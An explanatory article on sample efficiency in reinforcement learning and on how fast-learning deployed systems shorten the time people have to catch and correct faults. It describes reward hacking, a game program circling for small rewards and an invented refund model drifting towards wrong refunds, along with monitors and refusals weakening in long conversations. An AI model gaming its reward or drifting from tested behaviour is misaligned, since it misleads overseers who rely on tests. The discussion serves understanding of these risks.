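# Sample efficiency in reinforcement learning and the time left to correct deployed systems

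## What counts as a sample, and what happens between a test and wide use

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself so that actions with higher scores become more likely. Engineers have used it to train backgammon and Go programs, balloon controllers and, more recently, language models. The sample efficiency of a learner is how little experience it needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers have mostly cared about it because trials on a real machine take time and wear out parts. It also affects how long people have to correct a mistake. If a system needs months of experience to change its behaviour, its makers have months to notice that the change is a bad one, but they have only an afternoon if the system can change that quickly.

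### A robot that learns to walk

Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, describe a four-legged robot with a body 15 centimetres across and two motors in each leg. At every step a computer reads 24 numbers, among them the angles of the joints and the direction in which the robot should be heading, and chooses a movement. An overhead camera then measures where the robot has got to. The reward, which is the score for that step, is the distance covered in the wanted direction:

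r = (new position − old position) · u

Here u is a unit vector pointing in the desired direction. The reward is proportional to the distance the robot moves along u, so a sideways step earns nothing and a backward step earns a negative reward. When the robot moves more than 30 centimetres from the centre, u turns to point back towards the centre, so the robot walks back and forth and nobody has to carry it to a starting line.

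A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. The simpler of the two algorithms that Lupu and colleagues tried chooses among eight ready-made leg movements. For each one, it keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow if the robot makes that movement now. It usually picks the movement with the highest estimate, but about a quarter of the time it picks at random, because otherwise it would never retry movements that looked poor at first. After each step, it compares its estimate with the reward received and its estimate for the next movement. It then shifts the old estimate a little towards the new evidence and passes part of the correction back to the movements that led up to it. In all five trials, the robot was walking slowly but competently after about an hour, at two to four centimetres a second.

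Many learners get their experience in episodes, each of which is one complete attempt at a task. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) examines Atari video games, where an episode begins when the game resets and often ends when the player loses the last life. The Open Ant trains without episodes, in one long walk that pauses whenever somebody has to untangle it from its cables.

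### Frames, steps, episodes and hours

A sample is one unit of experience that a learner gets from its environment, and sample counts cause a good deal of confusion when they don't specify the unit. Each trial with the Open Ant robot lasted 80 minutes. The simple algorithm made a decision every 0.5 seconds, or 9,600 steps per trial. The second algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, made one every 0.12 seconds, or 40,000 steps. The robot can accept a command every 0.05 seconds, and at that rate a trial of the same length would have 96,000 steps, ten times as many as with the simple algorithm.

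Episodes are a worse unit than steps. Early Atari researchers trained every program for a fixed number of episodes. Machado and colleagues explain that this is misleading because better players survive longer in many games, so a program that learns a decent policy early gets more experience than its rivals from the same number of episodes. They recommend counting frames, the still images that make up the game's video, including those a program skips. Most programs repeat each chosen action for four or five frames, so they make fewer decisions than the frame count suggests. An hour of play at 60 frames a second is 216,000 frames, but only 54,000 decisions for a program that acts on every fourth frame. Machado and colleagues include the skipped frames because the designer chooses how often a program acts.

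Hours are ambiguous too, because a simulator can run thousands of copies of a robot at once. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) taught a real robot dog to walk in 20 minutes. For comparison, they cite two projects that trained in simulation, one by Rudin and colleagues and one by Kumar and colleagues.

| Project | Experience | Steps | Time the robot lived through | Time on the clock |
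|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | real | 20,000 | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Lupu and colleagues, second algorithm | real | 40,000 | 80 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Rudin and colleagues | simulated | 14.7 million | 80 hours | 20 minutes |
| Kumar and colleagues | simulated | 1.2 billion | about 4.5 months | 1 day |

Smith's robot dog and Rudin's simulated robot both learned "in 20 minutes", but Rudin's used 735 times as many steps. Its steps were shorter, so it used 240 times as many hours of experience. The robots and the terrain also differed, so neither ratio is a fair comparison. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) describes training walking policies for humanoid robots on a single graphics card, with thousands of simulated robots running in parallel. That is very fast, but the training time is again a poor guide to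 how many samples the learner needed.

Sample counts also leave out some experience entirely. Before running the simpler algorithm on the real Open Ant robot, Lupu and colleagues chose its settings by trying 100 configurations in simulation, ten times each. The hour of walking does not include those 1,000 runs.

### Saving trials by calculating more

Sample efficiency is different from compute efficiency, which is how little calculation a learner needs to reach the same performance. Improving one often worsens the other. Soft Actor-Critic and related algorithms store every step and train a neural network on the stored steps, so a designer can get more out of each real step by training on it repeatedly, though this takes more computation. The number of training updates per step of new experience is the updates-to-data ratio, usually written σ.

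Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured the exchange rate on simulated control tasks. They studied value-based methods, in which a network learns to estimate future reward. The amount of data D needed to reach a fixed level of performance followed a curve of this form:

D(σ) ≈ D₀ + (β/σ)^α

The constants D₀, α and β depend on the task and the target. As σ rises the second term shrinks, so the learner needs fewer real steps, but never fewer than D₀, however hard it studies them. The calculation C grows according to

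C(σ) ≈ 10 · N · B(σ) · σ · D(σ)

where N is the number of weights in the network (the numbers that training adjusts) and B is how many stored steps go into each update. Suppose that doubling σ cuts the data needed by 30 percent. The learner then makes 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times as many updates in total. It has saved almost a third of its trials and, with N and B unchanged, paid for them with 40 percent more calculation. A designer can also spend calculation on a larger network, and *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) deals with how to divide a budget between the two.

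Raising σ alone can make a learner worse, because it overfits to its early experience or loses some of its ability to learn from later experience. Smith and colleagues found that several standard ways of stabilising the network reduced these problems enough to make heavy reuse worthwhile. Algorithms of the kind they used make up to 20 times the usual number of updates, at which point the computer, rather than the robot, limits the speed of training.

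Which of the two efficiencies matters depends on what is scarce. Experience is plentiful in a simulator, but a system that learns from its users has to wait for people to do or say something, so the number of samples it needs determines how fast it can change. A service that collects 10,000 ratings a day needs ten days to train a behavior that takes 100,000 ratings, but less than two and a half hours if the behavior takes only 1,000.

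### From training to release and back

Most developers of large models still work in a cycle that assumes a model doesn't change after release. They train a model, then stop and save a checkpoint, a copy of its weights at that moment. Testers examine the checkpoint, and the developer releases it as a frozen model, meaning its weights stay the same while people use it. The developer then trains a new version in light of complaints and measurements from the field, and the cycle repeats. Seo and colleagues describe a similar cycle in robotics. Engineers train a policy in simulation, put it on the real machine, discover that the simulator had the physics or the sensors slightly wrong, correct the simulator and train again from the start. They repeat this until the policy is reliable. Seo and colleagues cut training to 15 minutes to shorten this whole cycle.

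People can discover a fault at several points in the cycle. During training, they can watch both the score and the behaviour, and they need to watch both because reward hacking looks like progress on a chart of scores. Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Machado and colleagues note that a game-playing program can raise its score by circling endlessly through small rewards while ignoring what a human player would call the point of the game.

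Testing before release is the next chance to catch problems. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues list the usual methods: sets of questions with known answers, long conversations, tasks in which the model uses tools, and red-teaming, where people try to provoke bad behaviour. Testers also examine variants of the model, such as one without its safety training, to learn what a determined user might get out of it.

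After release, automatic monitors can screen the model's inputs, outputs and written reasoning. Users can also report faults, and heavy use exposes rare ones that testing would probably miss. If a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 has roughly a one in ten chance of catching it. A service with a million conversations a day will produce it about ten times daily, though someone still has to notice it. Because the model is frozen, the fault stays the same in every copy, so investigators can reproduce it and the developer can replace every copy with one corrected version. The developer also compares the corrected version with the old one, since retraining can introduce new faults.

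### How a released system can still change

A model's behaviour can change even when the model is frozen, because the system around it selects the text it receives, and that text can contain information from past use. Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems into levels by where this information accumulates. They use the term "continual learning" for all the adaptive levels, though many writers reserve it for lasting change.

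A small example runs through all the levels. A user tells an assistant that she wants prices in euros.

At the lowest level, which Pacchiardi and colleagues call frozen (CL0), the system treats every query separately, so it answers her next question in dollars.

At CL1 the system adapts within a session. The earlier turns of the conversation stay in the model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, so the assistant uses euros until she closes the conversation. This is in-context learning, and ordinary chatbots do it routinely.

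At CL2, the system saves a note outside the model and retrieves it later, and the model's weights don't change. The assistant still uses euros in a new session a week later because it retrieves the note. Chatbot memory features work this way, as do the instruction files that coding assistants keep for themselves.

At CL3 the system's parameters, usually its weights, change in response to experience. There may be no note to read or delete, and the change can affect answers unrelated to currency. If the developer pools the learning from all users into one model, the change can also reach people who never asked for euros. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe weight changes after deployment, excluding ordinary new releases, as still being actively researched. But a few commercial products that retrain on data from their users within hours come close to this level.

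One system can combine several levels, and the same notation covers them all. Let z stand for everything the system carries with it, including the conversation so far, its stored notes and its weights. The system draws its answer to an input x from a probability distribution p(· | z, x). In a frozen system z never changes, so a test of how the system answers x stays informative. In the others each exchange updates z, and the same question can get a different answer next month. Drift is a change in behaviour from the version that was tested.

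Two copies of one tested checkpoint can come to behave differently just because they serve different people. Developers also tune monitors on the released checkpoint, so once the system has learned something new, a monitor may raise alarms about inputs the system now handles correctly, or miss a kind of failure that did not exist when the system was tested. A keynote talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), raises the same concern about training, since many techniques for aligning a model with its developers' intentions also assume a single model that does not change.

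How serious this is at each level is still partly conjecture. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite present-day failures at CL1, where long conversations weaken a model's refusals. They call similar failures plausible for stored notes and changing weights, but the parallels they offer come mostly from one-off retraining. They also grant that a filter for plainly harmful output is still somewhat useful however the system came to produce that output. They argue for testing whole courses of learning, as well as single checkpoints, because such filters would miss some cases and catch others too late.

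### The two meanings of the gap

A gap between testing and deployed behaviour may mean either of two things. One is the time, measured in days or hours, between the test of a system and its use by many people. During that time the developer can test further, release to a few users first, and withdraw the system with little disruption if something is wrong. The other is a difference, measured in error rates, between how the system behaved in the test and how it behaves in use.

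A system can behave differently after release even if it has stopped learning. Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 walking policies in simulation, picked ten that ranged from mediocre to the fastest, and ran each on the real Open Ant for ten minutes with learning switched off. All ten walked in the right direction, but the policy that was best in simulation came sixth on the real robot.

Learning on the spot can remove that kind of error. Smith and colleagues trained their robot dog outdoors, on grass, on mulch and on a hiking trail, without a simulator that could model the ground incorrectly. They point out that a policy trained in simulation has only the experience its designers thought to provide. The effect of fast learning on the difference between tested and actual behaviour therefore depends on what the system is learning from.

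An invented example shows how the two gaps can move in opposite directions. A shop uses a model to decide on refunds. In January it tests a frozen model, which grants 2 percent of the refunds it should refuse. The shop tries the model on a few customers, then opens it to everyone 30 days after the test, and the error rate in general use is 3 percent. In June the shop switches to a model that keeps learning from customers' ratings and can change its behaviour after only a few hundred of them. Confident that it can retrain quickly if anything goes wrong, the shop tests this model in the morning, finds 2 percent again, and releases it to every customer by the evening. Customers give high ratings when they get refunds, and within a week the model's error rate reaches 10 percent. The time between test and wide use has fallen from 30 days to less than one, while the difference between tested and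 actual behaviour has grown from one percentage point to eight. If the shop had rewarded correct decisions instead, the same fast learning might have reduced the model's errors that week.

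## 1990s to 2019: why trial and error needed so many trials

The refund model in the last example changed its behaviour after a few hundred ratings. The best-known reinforcement learning systems of the 2010s needed millions of attempts to learn a single game. Their algorithms were wasteful, but some of those attempts were unavoidable, and theorists have been working out how many since the 1990s.

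### Markov decision processes

Theorists usually describe a learner's surroundings as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a table of probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, a), which we can take to lie between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Suppose a warehouse delivery cart can stand in 100 places and have 10 battery levels, which gives 1,000 states. It can carry out 10 commands, such as driving to the next aisle or recharging, and it earns a reward when it delivers something. It doesn't know in advance how likely each command is to lead to each state, so it has to learn from experience that, for example, the slippery floor by the loading door often sends it into the wrong aisle.

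The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards counting for less:

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, as much as an immediate one. A cart that earned the full reward of 1 at every step forever would have a value of 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The same expression, often called the effective horizon, is roughly the number of steps ahead the learner has to consider.

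No learner can be sure of finding the best policy from a limited amount of experience, because that experience might be unrepresentative. Theorists settle for a policy that is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(learned policy) ≥ V(best policy) − ε

Here ε is the shortfall we will accept, and δ is the risk that the learner misses even that target. The sample complexity is the number of steps of experience that is enough, or necessary, to meet that target.

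### The first guarantees

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002; first presented in 1998) gave the first guarantee of this kind for MDPs in general. Earlier proofs had shown only that certain algorithms would end up with the best policy if they tried every action in every state infinitely often.

Their algorithm, E³ (for "Explicit Explore or Exploit"), keeps a record of what has happened in each state. In an unfamiliar state, it picks the action it has tried least. Once it has tried every action there often enough to estimate where each one leads, it marks the state as known. Whenever it reaches a known state, it uses these estimates to calculate which policy earns the most reward without leaving the known states, and which policy is most likely to leave them within a set number of steps. If the first policy is close enough to the best possible,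 the algorithm adopts it. Otherwise, it follows the second.

Kearns and Singh proved that at least one of these policies is always useful. If the best policy in the whole MDP earns much more than any policy can earn inside the known region, it must collect the extra reward outside. It must therefore have a reasonable chance of leaving, and the algorithm can find a policy that leaves at least as often. Each exit adds to the record of an unfamiliar state. Because the number of states is finite, exploration ends after a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of states, the horizon, 1/ε and 1/δ. "Polynomial" means that the number of steps grows like a fixed power of these quantities, such as the square or the cube, instead of multiplying with each added state.

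The number of times E³ has to try each action in a state before that state counts as known grows polynomially, as (NTG/ε)⁴, where N is the number of states, T the horizon and G the most reward obtainable in T steps. For the cart, with T and G both about 100 and ε = 1, that is 10²⁸ tries of every command in every state. The proof established that efficient learning was possible in principle, but the number was far too large to use in planning an experiment.

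Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, found a simpler algorithm. It starts with a model in which every action it has not yet tried enough earns the largest possible reward for ever, and it always follows the best policy according to that model. The cart therefore heads for an aisle it has never visited, and either finds the aisle as good as the model predicted or gathers data that correct the model. Engineers had long used this kind of optimism as a trick, and Brafman and Tennenholtz explained why it works. A more recent version, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) analyses, adds to each action's estimate a bonus proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the learner has tried that action. Four times as many tries halve the bonus, so the learner has less and less reason to explore actions it has tried often.

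Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, instead counted the steps at which a learner's behaviour falls short of near-optimal, and showed that a variant of R-max keeps this number below a fixed limit however long it runs. The limit grows as S²A, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions, because a full table of transition probabilities has S²A entries. For the cart that is 10 million entries. Kakade could prove only that a number proportional to SA, 10,000 for the cart, was necessary, which left open whether a learner needs an accurate model of its surroundings. It does not need one, since Delayed Q-learning, a later algorithm that Langford points to in *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, achieves SA growth, although with a worse dependence on the horizon and on ε.

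Kakade's guarantee limits how many poor steps a learner takes, but not when it takes them. A learner could behave well for a year, then reach a state it has never visited and start experimenting there. A test during that year would have missed this. Kakade remarked that reinforcement learning, unlike learning from labelled examples, has no sharp boundary between training and testing. The boundary that developers later relied on came from how they built and released their systems.

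### Ten billion samples for a warehouse cart

A learner that explores has to reach the informative states and gather enough data there. Theorists study the data-gathering problem alone by giving the learner a generative model, which is a simulator that it can set to any state. The learner picks an action, and the simulator returns a next state drawn from the true probabilities. The obvious method is to query every state-action pair n times, record how often each next state comes up, and calculate the best policy for the resulting table of frequencies.

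Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013), in *Minimax PAC bounds on the sample complexity of reinforcement learning*, showed that this method needs about

SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples in total, multiplied by a constant and by the logarithm of SA/δ. "Minimax" refers to the number that the best possible method needs on the hardest problem of a given size.

The factor SA appears because the learner estimates the value of each state-action pair separately. Trying a left turn in aisle 4 doesn't improve its estimate for a left turn in aisle 5. The factor 1/ε² appears because the error in an average of n random results shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

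A careless calculation gives a fourth power instead of a cube. At each step, a mistake in the estimated probabilities can affect all the value at stake, which is up to 100 for the cart. Over about 100 steps, these mistakes could add up to 100 × 100 = 10,000. Since the error from n samples per pair shrinks only as 1/√n, the learner would need on the order of 10,000² = 100 million samples per pair.

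Azar and colleagues noticed that the worst case can't happen at every step, because the variance of the total reward is at most 100² and is divided among the steps. Divided evenly over 100 steps, it is 100 per step, which is a standard deviation of 10. The mistakes then add up to 100 × 10 = 1,000, and the number of samples per pair falls to 1,000², or one million, which is (1/(1 − γ))³.

They also described problems on which no algorithm could do better. These problems contain states that mostly lead back to themselves, so a small error in estimating the chance of staying put compounds over the whole horizon.

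For the cart, S = 1,000, A = 10 and γ = 0.99. We ask for a policy within ε = 1 of the best, which is 1 percent of the highest possible value:

- SA = 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 pairs
- 1/(1 − γ)³ = 100³ = 1,000,000
- 1/ε² = 1
- total = 10,000 × 1,000,000 × 1 = 10,000,000,000 samples

A real cart that made a decision every half second, as the simpler of the Open Ant's two algorithms did, would need about 158 years. A simulator running a million steps a second would need less than three hours.

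If we halve ε to 0.5, the total rises to 40 billion. If we leave ε at 1 and raise γ to 0.999, the total rises a thousandfold, to 10 trillion. Some of that increase comes from the choice of units, because the highest possible value also rises, from 100 to 1,000. If we keep the tolerated shortfall at 1 percent of the highest possible value, ε becomes 10 and the total is 100 billion, so a horizon ten times as long needs ten times as many samples.

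The figure of 10 billion also leaves out the constant and the logarithm. An earlier conference paper, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2012), gave explicit constants for estimating the values of actions. With ε just below 1 and a 5 percent risk of failure, the constant and logarithm together multiply the total by 68 × ln(12 × 10,000/0.05), or about 1,000. The proof therefore guarantees success only after some 10 trillion samples, though a learner may well succeed with far fewer.

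The theory has since needed some repairs. The 2013 result for learning a policy, as opposed to estimating values, covered only small values of ε, and later papers extended it. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, proved the formula for the full range of ε with the logarithm log(SA/δ). They also report gaps in the 2013 proof that no method can do better, and supply a new proof for learners that decide in advance how often to sample each pair. These gaps did not put the main part of the formula in doubt, because Zurek and Chen list a separate 2020 result that has the same cube, differs only in its smaller logarithm, and also covers learners that choose their samples as they go.

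A bound of this kind describes the hardest problem of a given size, for a learner that stores a separate entry for every pair of state and action. Real problems are usually easier. If we recorded each of the Open Ant's 24 readings merely as high or low, there would be 2²⁴ states and, with eight movements, about 134 million pairs. The formula would then give an impractically large number of samples, yet the robot was walking after an hour, or 7,200 decisions. It walked slowly, well short of the best possible gait, and because similar readings call for similar movements, it didn't have to learn each one from scratch. Kearns and Singh acknowledged in 2002 that their results did not extend to such large sets of states. Engineers gave up the guarantees and moved to neural networks, which apply what they learn about one state to similar states.

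### The combination lock

The generative model let the learner start from any state. A learner in the real world has to reach the informative states on its own, and a standard example shows how hard this can be.

A lock opens only if the learner makes the right choice at each of H steps. One wrong choice leads to a dead end for the rest of the attempt, and the only reward comes when the lock opens. With two actions per step, a learner that chooses at random needs about 2ᴴ attempts to open the lock, as *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) experiments with a lock where two of the four actions at each step are safe, so a random learner gets through 20 steps about once in a million attempts. With ten actions and one right choice, as in the lock in *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning from Offline Observation Alone*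 (2024), a random learner's chance of getting through 20 steps would be 1 in 10²⁰.

The lock is easy for a learner that remembers what it has tried and can recognise a dead end. It repeats the actions it knows are safe until it reaches a step where it doesn't know one, then tries an action it hasn't tried there. Each failed attempt rules out one wrong action. There are nine wrong actions at each of 20 steps, 180 in all, so the lock opens by the 181st attempt. E³ and R-max explore in roughly this way. If the dead ends look exactly like the right path, though, the learner has to try the codes one by one.

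Most practical algorithms explored as the simpler Open Ant algorithm did, by taking a random action perhaps one time in ten. On a lock, a learner that has found the first ten right choices will usually spoil the attempt with a random action before it gets any further. Kakade described a related failure in policy-gradient methods, which work out which small change to the policy would increase the reward and then make that change. On a long chain with a reward only at the far end, a random policy almost never reaches the reward, so the estimated gradient is zero. This estimate is very accurate, since the true gradient is tiny, but it doesn't show which way to change the policy.

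The lock combines two difficulties that can also occur separately. Sparse reward means that a learner rarely receives any reward, so it has little to learn from. Delayed credit means that the reward arrives long after the actions that earned it, so the learner can't tell which of them mattered.

Trial and error can take many trials because rewards are rare or because it is hard to tell which actions earned them. If only one button on a panel of a million gives a reward, finding it takes half a million presses on average, though the reward comes as soon as the button is pressed, so the learner knows which action earned it. The second problem arises if a learner has to set 20 dials with ten positions each and gets a score after each attempt for the number of dials in the right position. Rewards are common, because even a random setting gets two dials right on average. But the learner sees only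 the total, so it has to turn one dial at a time to find out which ones earned it. That takes fewer than 200 attempts if the score is exact. If luck adds or removes a few points each time, the learner must repeat every comparison until the luck averages out.

Sparse reward and delayed credit also have different remedies. A learner with sparse reward needs better exploration, a demonstration or some reward for partial progress, while one with delayed credit needs a better way to estimate what each action contributed. Rewarding partial progress can help with both problems, but it risks reward hacking.

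### Backgammon, Atari, Dota and StarCraft

The practical successes of these years came mainly from games, where attempts cost almost nothing.

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself. A neural network estimated each side's chances from the board position. The program corrected its estimates after every move, much as the Open Ant does, so information about who won gradually spread back to its estimates for opening positions. The version trained on 1.5 million games lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games.

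Backgammon suits this method unusually well. Every game between sensible players ends with a winner, so reward is delayed but not sparse, and the dice lead the program to new positions without deliberate exploration.

The deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play 49 Atari games from the images on the screen. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a fresh copy for each game on 50 million decisions. Each decision covered four frames, so each game required 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play. All 49 games together required more than five years of play.

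DQN stored its latest million steps and trained on random samples from them, making one update for every four decisions. Each update used 32 stored steps, so DQN trained on each step about eight times on average before discarding it. Later methods learned much more from the same amount of play.

DQN explored by choosing random actions. It did very well at games such as *Breakout*, in which a player who moves at random soon hits the ball and scores. Random exploration failed in *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb down ladders, get past a rolling skull and fetch a key before scoring any points. DQN scored zero after 38 days of play.

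By 2019, OpenAI Five and Google DeepMind's AlphaStar were training on far more trials. OpenAI Five played the team game Dota 2, and AlphaStar played the strategy game StarCraft II.

| System | Experience in training | Time at the speed people play |
|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon, 1.5-million-game version | 1.5 million games | about 28 years, at ten minutes a game |
| DQN | 200 million frames per Atari game | 38 days per game |
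| AlphaStar, first public version | two weeks of parallel play | up to 200 years per player |
| OpenAI Five | ten months, with interruptions | about 45,000 years |

These were much harder problems, so the table doesn't show that algorithms were getting worse. A Dota 2 match lasts about 45 minutes, during which the program makes about 20,000 decisions. When OpenAI announced the system in 2018, it said it had raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training. The higher value gives an effective horizon of more than 3,000 decisions, compared with 100 for the warehouse cart.

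Neither team relied on random exploration alone. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI Five was rewarded for winning and also received small rewards during each game, for instance for gaining resources. OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions in April 2019.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained AlphaStar to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded human games. Imitation alone made it better than 84 percent of ranked players, and 44 days of reinforcement learning then took the final version above 99.8 percent. The human games saved an unknown but surely vast number of trials, because a beginner who gives random commands has very little chance of building an army, let alone winning with it.

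### Robots, patients and factories

None of this was much use where a trial takes time or can do harm. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, calculated that even Rainbow, an improved successor of DQN, needed 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to reach typical human scores on Atari games that most people pick up within minutes. He also pointed out that training was unreliable. In one example, ten runs of the same algorithm on a simple balancing task differed only in their random numbers, and three failed. On a real machine, the failed runs would also have taken time and could have done harm.

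*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) trained robot arms to pick objects out of a bin, using 580,000 attempts made by seven robots over four months. The trained robots succeeded in 96 percent of grasps on objects they had never handled, but they had learned only one skill, and few organisations could set aside seven robots for four months to teach it.

A factory process can be slower still. If a chemical plant takes an hour to settle after each adjustment, it provides 8,760 trials a year, and DQN's 50 million decisions would take about 5,700 years.

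In medicine the learner can't explore at all, because each trial would be carried out on a patient. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, used hospital records instead. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and the doses of two kinds of treatment into 25 actions, which gives 18,750 pairs. Their main set of records covered about 17,000 admissions, each with at most about 18 four-hour steps, so an even spread would give no more than around 16 observations per pair. The actual spread was uneven because doctors rarely give treatments they expect to be harmful or useless, which leaves the least data where a learner would be trying something new.

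*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning in real systems. Limited samples are one of them, and several others make the shortage worse. A system that must respect safety limits while it is learning can't try everything. Machines wear out and customers change their habits, so old experience goes out of date. Existing records usually come from an already tuned controller, which does nearly the same thing every day. Feedback can also be slow, as when a shop has to wait weeks to learn whether a recommendation satisfied a customer.

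Better algorithms improved sample efficiency but did not solve the problem. In *Effective offline training and efficient online adaptation*, Ball (2023) still named poor sample efficiency as a key obstacle to deploying reinforcement learning systems. Ball observed that the main successes had come where large amounts of interaction were available, often through simulators.

### Simulators and the frozen policy

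A simulator gives a learner inexpensive, harmless trials. For a board game or a video game the simulator is perfect, because the game is itself a program. For everything else somebody has to build the simulator, and it will be wrong in places. Researchers usually guarded against these errors by training on many slightly different simulators at once. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) describes how OpenAI's robot hand learned to turn a block in its fingers from about 100 years of simulated experience, gathered in some 50 hours. The engineers varied the friction, the weights and other properties at random so that the policy would not depend on any one setting being right.

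Training in simulators made it natural to freeze a policy before release, because a released system gained experience too slowly for further learning to be worth much. An hour of extra play would have added about a tenth of a percent to DQN's training. To keep learning, a released system would also have had to keep exploring, deliberately doing things that looked wrong in front of customers or next to people. It would also have needed the training machinery, which filled a data centre in OpenAI Five's case.

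This helped testers because it gave them a fixed object to examine. Azar and colleagues and the other theorists had measured a learner by how much data it used, but a tester could now measure the finished policy and ignore how it had learned. Vinyals and colleagues tested three frozen checkpoints of AlphaStar: one after imitating people, one midway through reinforcement learning, and the final one. Each played anonymously on the public StarCraft server and earned a rating.

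Websites that choose which news story or advertisement to show were exceptions that fit the theory, because they could learn from every visitor. Each choice was a complete problem with an effective horizon of one step, and the reward was a click a few seconds later. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) tested a learner of this kind on a log of more than 33 million events from Yahoo's front page. Samples were plentiful, feedback was fast and a bad guess did little harm, so there was no strong reason to freeze such a system.

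Slow learning made corrections slow. The OpenAI Five team kept changing its program during those ten months to keep up with game updates and try new ideas. Starting again each time would have lost months of experience, so about once every two weeks they transferred the learned weights into the altered network, which they called surgery. At the end they trained a new version from scratch with the final design. It won more than 98 percent of its games against the original, but training it took two months. If testers had found a fault that surgery couldn't fix, the developers would have needed about two months to replace the policy.

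## From 2016: training systems to learn new tasks quickly

DQN learned each of its 49 Atari games from scratch with a separate copy of the network, so what it learned about ladders or bullets in one game didn't help with the next. A person who has played a dozen such games learns another one much faster. Meta-learning is an attempt to give machines the same advantage by training them on many tasks, so that they learn a new one from little experience. The idea goes back to the 1980s, and in 2016 two groups applied it to reinforcement learning with neural networks.

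### A slow loop and a fast loop

Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow*, give two reasons why systems like DQN needed so much experience. First, each update can change the weights only slightly, because a large change would overwrite what the network had already learned. Second, the network has a weak inductive bias, meaning it starts with hardly any assumptions. It can fit almost any pattern, so it needs a lot of data to rule out the wrong ones. A strong bias makes learning faster, provided it is correct.

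Botvinick and colleagues use an experiment that the psychologist Harry Harlow published in 1949 to illustrate how a learner can acquire a bias. Harlow showed a monkey two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered some food, and let it pick one. He used each pair for six rounds, sometimes swapping the objects' positions, before bringing out a new pair. After many pairs, the monkeys guessed in the first round and chose correctly in the other five. They had learned that the same object in a pair always hid the food and that its position didn't matter, so the first round was enough to show them which object to pick.

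Meta-learning has the same two levels. An inner loop learns within one task, as the monkey did in six rounds with one pair. An outer loop runs over many tasks and slowly adjusts how the inner loop learns. Botvinick and colleagues argue that fast learning always depends on slow learning of this kind, and they count evolution as the slowest loop.

### Two pulls on a slot machine

A slot machine with two arms shows how much the right assumption is worth. One arm pays out 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, but the learner doesn't know which is which. It pulls the left arm and wins. The probability that the left arm is the good one is now

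(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

If it wins on the left again, the probability becomes

(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.81/0.82 ≈ 0.988

A loss is just as informative. If the first pull had been a loss, the learner would have assigned a 90 percent probability to the right-hand arm being the good one, without having pulled it.

A learner with no prior knowledge of the machine treats every payout rate between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely for each arm, and assumes that the arms' rates are independent. After w wins in a row on the left, the probability that the left arm is better is (w + 1)/(w + 2).

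| Results on the left arm | Sure that left is better, knowing the 90/10 rule | Sure that left is better, knowing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 50% |
| 1 win | 90% | 67% |
| 2 wins | 98.8% | 75% |
| 8 wins | practically 100% | 90% |

To become 98.8 percent sure from the left arm alone, the second learner would need 80 wins in a row, and even an arm that wins 90 percent of the time produces such a run only about once in 4,600 attempts. In practice, the learner also has to pull the other arm. Both learners reason correctly, but the first is faster because it already knows how machines of this type work. The outer loop has to supply that knowledge.

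### Learning without changing the weights

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) described nearly the same way to do this at about the same time. Both used a recurrent network, which passes some of its activations (the numbers its units compute) from each step to the next, so the activations can hold a record of what has happened so far.

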